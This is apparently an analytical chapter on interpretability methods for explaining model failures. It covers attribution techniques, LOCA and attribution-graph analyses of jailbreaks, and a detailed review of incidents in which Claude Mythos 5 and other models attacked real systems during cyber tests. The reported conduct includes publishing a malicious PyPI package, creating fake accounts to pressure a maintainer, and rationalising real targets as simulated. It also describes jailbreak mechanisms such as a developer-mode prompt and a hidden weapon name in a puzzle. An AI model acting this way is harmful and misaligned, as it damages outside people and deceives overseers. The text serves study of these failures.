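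Across single-latent ablations that had any effect, attribution correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear probe. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, which read only the last token and so predicted no effect for latents active elsewhere. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. They also prove that observed activations and outputs usually cannot determine the effect of an intervention. Two networks could agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently when an investigator pushes an activation in a direction that none of those prompts produced.

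### Explaining one jailbreak with LOCA

OpenAI's studies average over many completions to find what a behaviour has in common. An investigator with a single jailbreak may need to know why that one worked. LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja's method for explaining individual jailbreaks, looks for the fewest changes to a jailbreak's activations that make the model refuse again. It compares the jailbreak with the plain request, which the model refused, and proceeds as follows:

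1. Pair the tokens of the two prompts and record the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply to each.
2. Measure how far the jailbreak's probabilities are from those of the refused request, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. For every token and every SAE direction, estimate how much that divergence would change if the jailbreak's activation took the refused request's value along that direction.
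4. Make the single change with the largest predicted reduction, leaving the rest of the activation alone.
5. Run the model again, recalculate all the estimates, and repeat until the first word matches that of the refusal.

The estimate in the third step is

predicted change = (∇KL · v)((h_original − h_jailbreak) · v)

where *v* is the SAE direction, *h* is the activation at the matching tokens and ∇KL is the gradient of the divergence. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, but it replaces a value with the one from the refused request instead of an average.

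Recalculating after each change is important because latents can duplicate one another. Suppose latents A and B carry the same information about harm, and changing either would reduce the divergence by 3. Latent C carries different information, and changing it would reduce the divergence by 2. A method that ranks latents only once would change A and then B, even though changing B after A would have no further effect. LOCA would change A, recalculate B's predicted effect as zero, and change C next.

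In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal after an average of six to eight changes. It needed about nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen 3 8B and 12 in Gemma 2 2B, and in Gemma 3 it succeeded reliably only from the middle layers onwards. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. Both were designed to choose latents for steering, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to this task. Both average the gradient over all tokens and rank the latents only once. On Gemma 2, LOCA also did worse when it ranked only once, and when it both ranked once and averaged over tokens.

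One of Kumar and Ahuja's examples is a jailbreak that tells Llama it is in a privileged developer mode and then requests help obtaining illegal firearms. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal: strengthening a latent that is active on harmful requests and weakening one that is active on requests to write code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming. This could be tested with an equally privileged role that has no connection to software, which should work less well if they are right.

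At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five changes, which are much harder to interpret. One latent had no clear meaning, another was active on descriptions of chemical companies, and the last change strengthened a latent associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that latent. Even a short list of changes is therefore less informative when the labels on its latents are unclear or wrong.

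It is also uncertain how specific these explanations are. LOCA worked about as well when the researchers randomly paired the tokens of the two requests, except for the chat-format tokens. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry the same safety-related information. In that case, LOCA can identify which information was missing from the jailbreak, but the position it came from in the refused request means little.

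Judging success by the first word also fails when a jailbroken reply begins with the same word as the refusal. This happened in 10% of successful jailbreaks on Llama, sometimes because the model started to refuse and then complied. LOCA has almost nothing to correct in those cases. Kumar and Ahuja also graded full replies for 50 jailbreaks after 20 changes, and LOCA still prevented more harmful answers than the other two methods.

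### Attribution graphs and the life of a jailbreak

LOCA lists changes at one layer. An attribution graph also estimates how features in different layers affect one another, so it can suggest a sequence of steps from the prompt to the reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

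The researchers first replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features from a transcoder. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP block does to its input, while an SAE learns to rebuild an activation. The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers added "error nodes" that make up the difference on the prompt under study. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With the attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed, each feature affects later features in proportion to its activation. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a later feature, the link between them has a weight of 1.5. The researchers then removed weak links and grouped related features by hand.

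The graph was easy to follow when the request directly asked for instructions to make a weapon. Features for the weapon and features for making things together activated features for dangerous requests, and then features for refusal. The jailbreak hid the weapon's name in a word puzzle. Claude spelled out the name, began to give instructions, and refused only after completing a sentence.

The graph suggests that Claude answered without recognizing the hidden word. Separate groups of features each promoted part of the spelling, and their results were combined only in the output. No feature for the weapon was involved, so the refusal features had nothing to respond to.

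Even after writing the weapon's name, Claude did not refuse. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were active, but features for a request to make the weapon were not. To test whether this gap mattered, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the missing features on the weapon's name. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. They set the feature to ten times its later activation, which may be outside its normal range. But activating other features that respond to the same word never made refusal the most likely reply at any strength they tried, so the effect depended on which feature they activated as well as how strongly.

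Once Claude had restated the request in its own words, the missing features became active at about 80% of their level on the direct request. By then it was mid-sentence and much more likely to continue than to break off. The graph linked the eventual refusal to features that mark the start of a new sentence. The researchers therefore predicted that changing the prompt to discourage sentence breaks would delay the refusal, and the change did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. This result supports the explanation, although it comes from one attack on one model.

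The same experiment exposed a gap in the method, because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. With those patterns frozen, switching off the new-sentence features mostly made Claude refuse in different words. When the researchers let the patterns change, Claude kept complying, so the important effect ran through attention. Graphs also include only active features, so they cannot directly show why a refusal feature stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found the missing features by comparing the jailbreak with the direct request. They report that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

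Graphs can also distinguish failures that look alike. Lindsey and colleagues studied the Anthropic model trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. One feature representing those errors was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. The model often added an unrequested verse about the task to its poems, and suppressing the features related to the errors cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model also recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, but the graph for that answer showed stronger direct paths from ordinary cooking features. This may be because training had directly rewarded adding chocolate but never the extra verse. The error features still contributed, since suppressing them changed the answer from chocolate to vegetables.

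### Do jailbreaks reroute computation?

Case studies cannot show how jailbreaks usually work. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, looked for a general pattern by comparing graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat. Each pair contained a harmless prompt and an attack, and four of the attacks succeeded. The researchers tested four measures of how the graph changed between the two prompts:

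| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting: change in the strength of the harmless prompt's main paths | 0.461 | 0.010 |
| Overall difference between the graphs | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Emergence: features that appear only under attack | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Suppression: features whose activation falls by more than half | −0.127 | 0.503 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around safety features rather than suppressing them. Trying four measures raises the chance of a lucky result, but only to about 4% if the measures are independent. The small number of successes is more worrying, because reclassifying one or two attacks could change the correlation considerably. At least two of the four successful replies opened with words that could begin a refusal, although the researchers report that these replies went on to give technical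 content.

The choice of comparison prompt is a more basic problem. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks about cooking techniques and the attack moves from cooking to explosives. Features for harmful requests are unlikely to be active on a cooking question, so comparing the two prompts is unlikely to reveal whether the attack suppresses those features. The study therefore provides little evidence against suppression. A better comparison would be the same harmful request without the jailbreak, as used in LOCA and by Lindsey and colleagues.

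The rerouting result was stronger among the 11 attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one. This group included all four successes, which had rerouting scores above 0.8, while the failures all scored below that. But Wagle and colleagues chose both the group and the threshold after seeing the results. When they ran 500 more pairs, every rerouting score was exactly zero, because the pairs combined unrelated topics and their graphs had no paths in common to compare. These zeros reflect a limitation of the measure, so they neither support nor contradict the original finding.

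Wagle and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in the four successful attacks by switching off the three features that had emerged most strongly in each, but none of the attempts worked. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features. They may also have switched off the wrong features, since they chose features by how active they were rather than by their estimated effect on the reply.

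### When the linear estimate fails

Attribution assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as a latent moves to its baseline. This assumption often fails when the latent is very active. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer depends on a latent's value *x* through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−x), and *x* is 6 on the failing prompt and −2 at baseline. Moving the latent to its baseline lowers the probability from 99.8% to 11.9%, a drop of 88 percentage points. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 8 gives an estimated drop of only 2 points, so the latent would probably miss the shortlist.

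The integrated gradients method corrects this by averaging the slope along the path. At *x* = 5, 3, 1 and −1, the slopes are about 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Their average, multiplied by 8, gives 89 points, which is close to the true value. The method needs one backward pass for each step, and more if the investigator must calculate a separate path for every component.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how often such errors matter when attribution estimates the effect of patching. They express the error as

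actual effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where *δ* is the change in the activation and *H* describes how the gradient itself changes around the starting point. Most of the error came from non-linear steps later in the network, and looking only at the component under study did not predict it. In one case in GPT-2, the attention head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked only 27th by attribution.

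They also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the first error term by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and the misranked head scored 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that inaccurate. Adding the error term back usually improved the estimate, and the misranked head rose to 12th. On one task in Pythia-410M, though, a single correction overshot and raised the average error for the most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the correction into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

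The accuracy of attribution also depends on the size of the intervention. Guo and colleagues found that attribution estimates matched the effects of small steering changes almost exactly. When they steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation, most of the actual effects differed from the estimates by more than half the estimated size.

These corrections don't help when either of two latents can produce the failure alone, because a score of zero is then accurate for both. The investigator has to test the two latents together, as with backup components.

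Attribution graphs can also be wrong because an intervention can change which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents at each token, such as the 16 with the highest scores. In five pairs of SAEs on small models, switching off one latent changed the set of active latents in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. A standard graph misses this change because it keeps the original set of active latents.

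The standard graph's median error for one pair was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Choosing the active latents again after the intervention reduced the error to 0.121. But this did not improve predictions of the model's output, and on a test of subject-verb agreement the corrected graph predicted the output less accurately than the standard one. A graph can therefore be more accurate about features but less accurate about behaviour, which is a good reason to validate it on the model's replies.

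### Choosing a baseline

An attribution score also depends on the baseline, the value that replaces the latent's actual one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many attribution failures to unstated choices like this one.

The wrong baseline can hide a latent's contribution to a failure. Suppose a latent like the assistant persona latent averages 3 in ordinary chats and 0.5 in web text, and has fallen to 1 on the failing prompt. Making it more active would make the bad completion less likely, so *g · d* is positive, say +0.4. With the chat average as the baseline, the score is −(0.4)(1 − 3) = 0.8, and the weakened latent appears near the top of the list. With the web average, the score is −(0.4)(1 − 0.5) = −0.2, and the latent seems to have worked slightly against the failure.

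Both scores are correct, but the first compares the failing prompt with other chats and the second compares it with web text. For a jailbreak, the refused version of the same request is usually the most informative baseline because the attack is almost the only difference between the two prompts. A failure without an attacker may have no such counterpart. In that case, the investigator can rank the latents against two or three plausible baselines and intervene first on those that score highly against all of them.

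## A full investigation: Claude models that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. On that reading, the incidents were mostly an operational failure.

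By 31 August, Anthropic was less sure of its July explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as faults in the models themselves. It left open whether the models had worked out that they were on the real internet. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said.

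The right remedy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If the models made an honest mistake, accurate prompts and a sealed network would remove the cause. If the drive to finish the task shaped what they believed, a model with an accurate prompt might find some other reason to carry on. A transcript in which a model attacks a real system while calling it simulated fits at least three hypotheses, but these hypotheses predict different results when an investigator edits the evidence.

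| Hypothesis | More signs that the system is real | A plain statement that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The model changes its mind and attacks less | It stops |
| Indifference | It may change its mind but attacks as often | It attacks as often |
| Biased reasoning | It explains the signs away and attacks as often | It stops, or looks for another excuse |

### The package upload

The case that worried Anthropic most was a run of almost 1,900 actions by Claude Mythos 5. The model reached the real internet at about action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It succeeded at about action 1,400, and fifteen outside systems installed the package. Mythos 5 then entered a security company's database using credentials that one of those systems had leaked.

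Mythos 5 called the environment simulated almost throughout its chain of thought. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack, but then concluded, fairly confidently, that it was in a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

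To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the preceding context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's chain of thought had clearly identified only three outputs, about 1%, as such signs. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

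The contrast probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. Unlike the copies, the original model had also read a prompt saying that there was no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to doubt that a system is real. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one such output, a simulation is still about 50 times as likely, so a careful reasoner would still call the system simulated. Seven independent outputs would multiply the odds by 2⁷ = 128, making a real system more likely. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven outputs. They were not independent, because a thorough simulation would fake all of them, but Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to find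 out whether it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of yes answers peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to the upload and fell to about 15% by action 250, although a model following the evidence should have said yes more often as the run went on. The share dropped almost to zero after the first compaction, a step that replaces an overlong transcript with a summary. It jumped to about 40% after a second compaction, although the summary could not have changed the outside systems. Mythos 5's answers evidently depended a great deal on how its context described the situation.

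The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not see. This difference suggests that something other than evidence about the internet shaped the answers, since the audience provides no such evidence. However, a promise of privacy may also hint that the questioner expects a confession. When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

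### Editing the evidence

For the resampling experiments, Anthropic chose two points in the transcript. At action 58, Mythos 5 was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, it was about to commit to the upload. Just before each point, the investigators edited the tool output or inserted new output to point more clearly to a real or a simulated system, for example by adding genuine or fake certificate information. They then let the model continue for five turns.

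At action 67, when Mythos 5 saw signs of a real system, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, it acted outside its sandbox in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. In one run, it described its target as the real package index "or a very complete simulation" and proceeded anyway.

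Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. That may be right, but writing that a target *might* be real is a weak test of awareness. When the investigators asked the resampled model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in 17% of runs with the added signs of realism and 10% of unedited ones, with wide, overlapping error bars. The edits may have changed what the model mentioned without changing its overall view much. If so, we would also expect its behaviour to stay the same under the honest-mistake hypothesis.

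A plain statement had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added one line to a tool output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, the rate of uploading the package by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of runs Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model was not indifferent to whether its targets were real. It seems to have needed near-certainty to reject the idea that it was in a simulation, but much weaker evidence to accept it. Biased reasoning fits this pattern better than either alternative. The model's answers also shifted with its context and audience, which is further evidence of biased reasoning.

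Another edit reminded Mythos 5 that only the hosts, services and accounts named in its task were in scope, without addressing whether the environment was real. The model never stopped without a reminder, but it stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three.

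Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity outweigh an instruction it has already read. The decline could also come from distance alone, if the model gives less weight to any text further back. Filling the gap with three turns of unrelated work would help separate these explanations. Every replay began with a transcript in which Mythos 5 was already pursuing its plan, so the rates may not apply to a model just starting the exercise.

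### Looking for unwritten doubts

The investigators then used natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens to search Mythos 5's activations for doubts it had not put into words.

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), an NLA description contained a signal that something was real, and nothing similar appeared in the surrounding text. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" had raised template lens scores at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched controls.

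Both results are weak. The lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points, and the model might have been unsure about something else, such as whether a login would work. Anthropic gives no control for the NLA count. A useful one would be the rate of such descriptions in a run where the internet really was simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description referred to a real checkout page just after the page had loaded, and another to a wallet that was real and funded, so "real" could mean that the page or wallet worked.

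NLAs also repeatedly described rationalization in 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. One description had the model "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the description may only summarize the text. If so, an investigator would have learned as much from the transcript alone. Anthropic thinks the white-box evidence weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, but is inconclusive on its own.

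### Which methods to trust

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, whose results depend on implementation details and leave more room for interpretation.

This ranking may seem surprising, since relying on the chain of thought went wrong in July. Long experience with a method makes its flaws more familiar, but it does not make a model's account of itself accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that both of its preferred methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. The case against the July explanation rests mostly on comparisons, such as between the same output with and without its context, or between answers to the same question asked openly and in private. These comparisons use the model's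 statements as data without assuming they are true.

Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check every classification by hand. A grader that is too strict distorts the rate for a single condition, but it often distorts two conditions in the same direction, leaving the difference between them roughly intact. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any absolute rate.

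### Similar incidents with different causes

An internal research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, also attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Midway through its exercise, the assigned target shut down automatically. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it believed were targets set up for other competitors. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

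When Anthropic resampled from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, although the transcript on its own looks like an honest mistake that the model corrected. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 57% chance of still continuing after 100 actions (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). If the chances were not independent, it might have continued much longer. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

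The rare decision to stop did depend on evidence. The model never stopped when the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. It stopped every time they inserted a statement at the start of its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. A neutral statement raised the rate of stopping to 14%, so some of the effect of an insertion may come from interrupting the model.

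This model also read the evidence differently in context. Fresh copies judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real system, while the original had judged only 31% that way. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because the comparison covers only the period when the model was debating whether the system was real. In follow-up questioning, the model at least partly conceded its bias every time. However, the follow-up question described how the model had explained away evidence of a real internet and then asked whether that was biased, so some of these concessions may have been mere agreement with the user.

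Two further edits suggest that having an impossible task and no way out contributed to the attack. When the investigators showed the model only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it never attacked the real systems, but it always began searching for other simulated targets. When they changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. NLAs add little. They indicated rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but continued anyway, and gave no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This second group may have been only the 15 remaining answers to the same question. If so, a true rationalization rate of 5% would produce no hits about half the time.

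Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Unlike the other two models, it recognized that the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers. It said it had authorization in 75% of answers, and in open-ended answers it usually guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organizers. Anthropic tested realism and authorization separately.

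| Edit | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all of Opus 4.7's remaining actions only read pages or data. Evidence about permission changed its behaviour, but evidence that the business was real made almost no difference. A developer who grouped these incidents as attacks on real systems might train models to check whether their targets are real, which would not have stopped Opus 4.7.

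Anthropic has less closely examined a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model never described its environment as simulated, and it repeatedly tried to abandon the task after accidentally making its target unreachable.

### The search for a cause in training

The edits show what Mythos 5 responded to in the transcript, but not why training produced a model that reasoned this way. Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and ran each five times per model. A grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while most older Claude models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

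These scores do not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than other models in simulated capture-the-flag exercises. It took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, even though the grader rated Opus 4.6's reasoning as more biased. Biased reasoning may be necessary for this kind of failure but not sufficient. Greater capability or persistence may also be needed, or the score may not capture whatever is distinctive about Mythos 5's reasoning.

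Anthropic also searched records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. In 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in this stage, and 2.0% late in it, the model recognized a constraint but argued its way around it. The examples were much milder than the incident. In certain tasks on a computer or website, the model sometimes justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the site was a mock-up. This also fell, from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes, but late in training it was still more common than in most other recent models.

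Since the rates fell, training probably did not reward such reasoning consistently. Training could still have rewarded the reasoning in a few tasks, or failed to remove a habit the model already had. In the mock-up cases, the model was also correct that the sites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

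Anthropic found one decision that it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries and one without. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without the tasks, partly because employees found it more usable. To test the tasks' effect, it later took a checkpoint from midway through training, with an average bias score of about 5.2, and continued training it with a broader set of them. The average fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which had started from the same checkpoint. Leaving the tasks out probably made the released model worse than it could have been. The checkpoint already had the bias, so the test does not show where the bias came from.

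Another experiment tested whether rewards for cheating can lead a model to attack outside systems. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In a simulation based on an incident involving OpenAI's models, a version of Opus 4.8 trained this way attacked outside infrastructure in 38% of runs. No production model did so, including Mythos 5. Rewards for cheating can therefore be enough to cause such attacks. But because Mythos 5 did not fail in that simulation, the experiment is only indirect evidence about what caused its own failure. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

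### Two accounts of the AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so the configuration error behind the earlier incidents was not a cause.

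Both organizations published assessments on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions. It examines one transcript in depth and then turns to the other eight. AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the run with the fake accounts and then tests how widely similar behaviour occurs.

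Järviniemi and colleagues made a compaction summary of the transcript up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to it, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model resume for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be in scope or would harm a real person.

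After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued attacking in all 25 runs with 16 edits, so the true rate was probably above 87%. When the investigators also added a section that explicitly ruled out an attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 30%. They counted preparing for an attack as continuing, so some of these runs did not include a completed attack.

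This appears to conflict with the package-upload case, in which one plain statement reduced the rate of the original action to 0%. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent tool output, while the AISI edits were part of a long summary, and Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests that recent text has more influence. AISI also let the model continue for ten times as many turns and counted a wider range of actions. Testing both kinds of edit on the same transcript, with the same definition of an attack, would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has done this.

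The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral wording in all their experiments, and Mythos 5 still continued attacking. The misleading words were therefore not necessary for the attack to continue, though they may have made it more likely in the original run.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 did not attack. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Testing only one wording could have led to a different conclusion about the OpenAI models.

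To test for motivated reasoning, the AISI team asked each model whether the maintainer was real and looked for 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model. In about 90% of its answers, it treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers use such assistants. Some answers cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

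All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would let Mythos 5 continue, and it made more of them than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence that the wish to complete the task influenced its reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so arguments that the maintainer was simulated were much more likely to be invalid. A better test would ask the same questions about a simulated maintainer, especially if admitting that the maintainer was simulated meant giving up the task.

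AISI's conclusions about Mythos 5 closely match those Anthropic reached in September about the package upload. In both cases, the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and it acknowledged harm less often as it went on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's October analysis as independent, but the technical report adds that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate inquiries would provide. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to help provide an outside check. In September, Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and staff for a review of the four earlier incidents, initially lasting eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts for another review.

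The October assessments differ in emphasis. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Järviniemi and colleagues focus on how Mythos 5 justified the attack in its own reasoning. How these fit together depends on what the model believed about the maintainer. Deceiving someone it took for a scripted character would be closer to playing a game than to lying, but the AISI experiments call into question whether it believed the maintainer was scripted.

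They differ more substantially over newer models. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether later models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize evaluations. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The AISI team declined to attribute the improvement to better alignment because Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

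The improvement may also be smaller than the AISI figures imply. In Anthropic's September simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These results may differ from AISI's partly because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity as severely harmful, and partly because an automated auditor actively tried to provoke misbehaviour.

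The experiment with extra boundary training is Anthropic's best evidence that training made the difference. But this experiment, too, used simulations, and the added tasks could have made the model better at recognizing a test as well as less biased. Researchers could try to separate these effects by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the same scenarios again. If the newer models still refused to attack, training would be the more likely explanation.

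## Whether explanations predict failures nobody has found

Anthropic and AISI investigated Mythos 5 after it had attacked real systems. An explanation is more useful to a developer if it also shows where a model will fail next. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can be used to evaluate models only if it produces reproducible, falsifiable claims that predict such failures.

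### Three levels of generalization

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation when the new case differs more from those already studied. Suppose an investigator decides that the role-play prompt works because safety training contained little fiction. If they predict that the same prompt will work again tomorrow, they are predicting only new samples of the same case, which anyone who has measured the behaviour rate could do without an explanation.

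The explanation predicts that a pirate will work as well as a villain, but that is a prediction about new prompts of the same kind, which is what most counterfactual edits test. The explanation also implies that other formats rare in safety training, such as legal contracts, should elicit harmful answers, which would be a new kind of failure with a trigger nobody had tried.

An explanation can succeed at one level and fail at the next because familiar examples often fit other explanations equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a model translating English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that leads to the masculine form could represent either the profession or the gender. Both descriptions fit every example, but only the first predicts that the model will use the masculine form for a female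 doctor. They also cite a real case in which a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text did not carry over to web text. Similarly, most jailbreak probes lost much of their accuracy on attack methods left out of their training.

### Undertrained tokens

Some strings make language models behave strangely for no visible reason. A model asked to repeat one may write a different word or garbled text. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is a single token in the vocabulary of several older models.

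The cause is that developers create the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and they usually choose its vocabulary using a separate, smaller body of text. If a string is common in that text but rare in the model's own training data, the vocabulary will contain a token that the model has hardly been trained on. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, several such tokens came from one document that repeated a long run of placeholder text.

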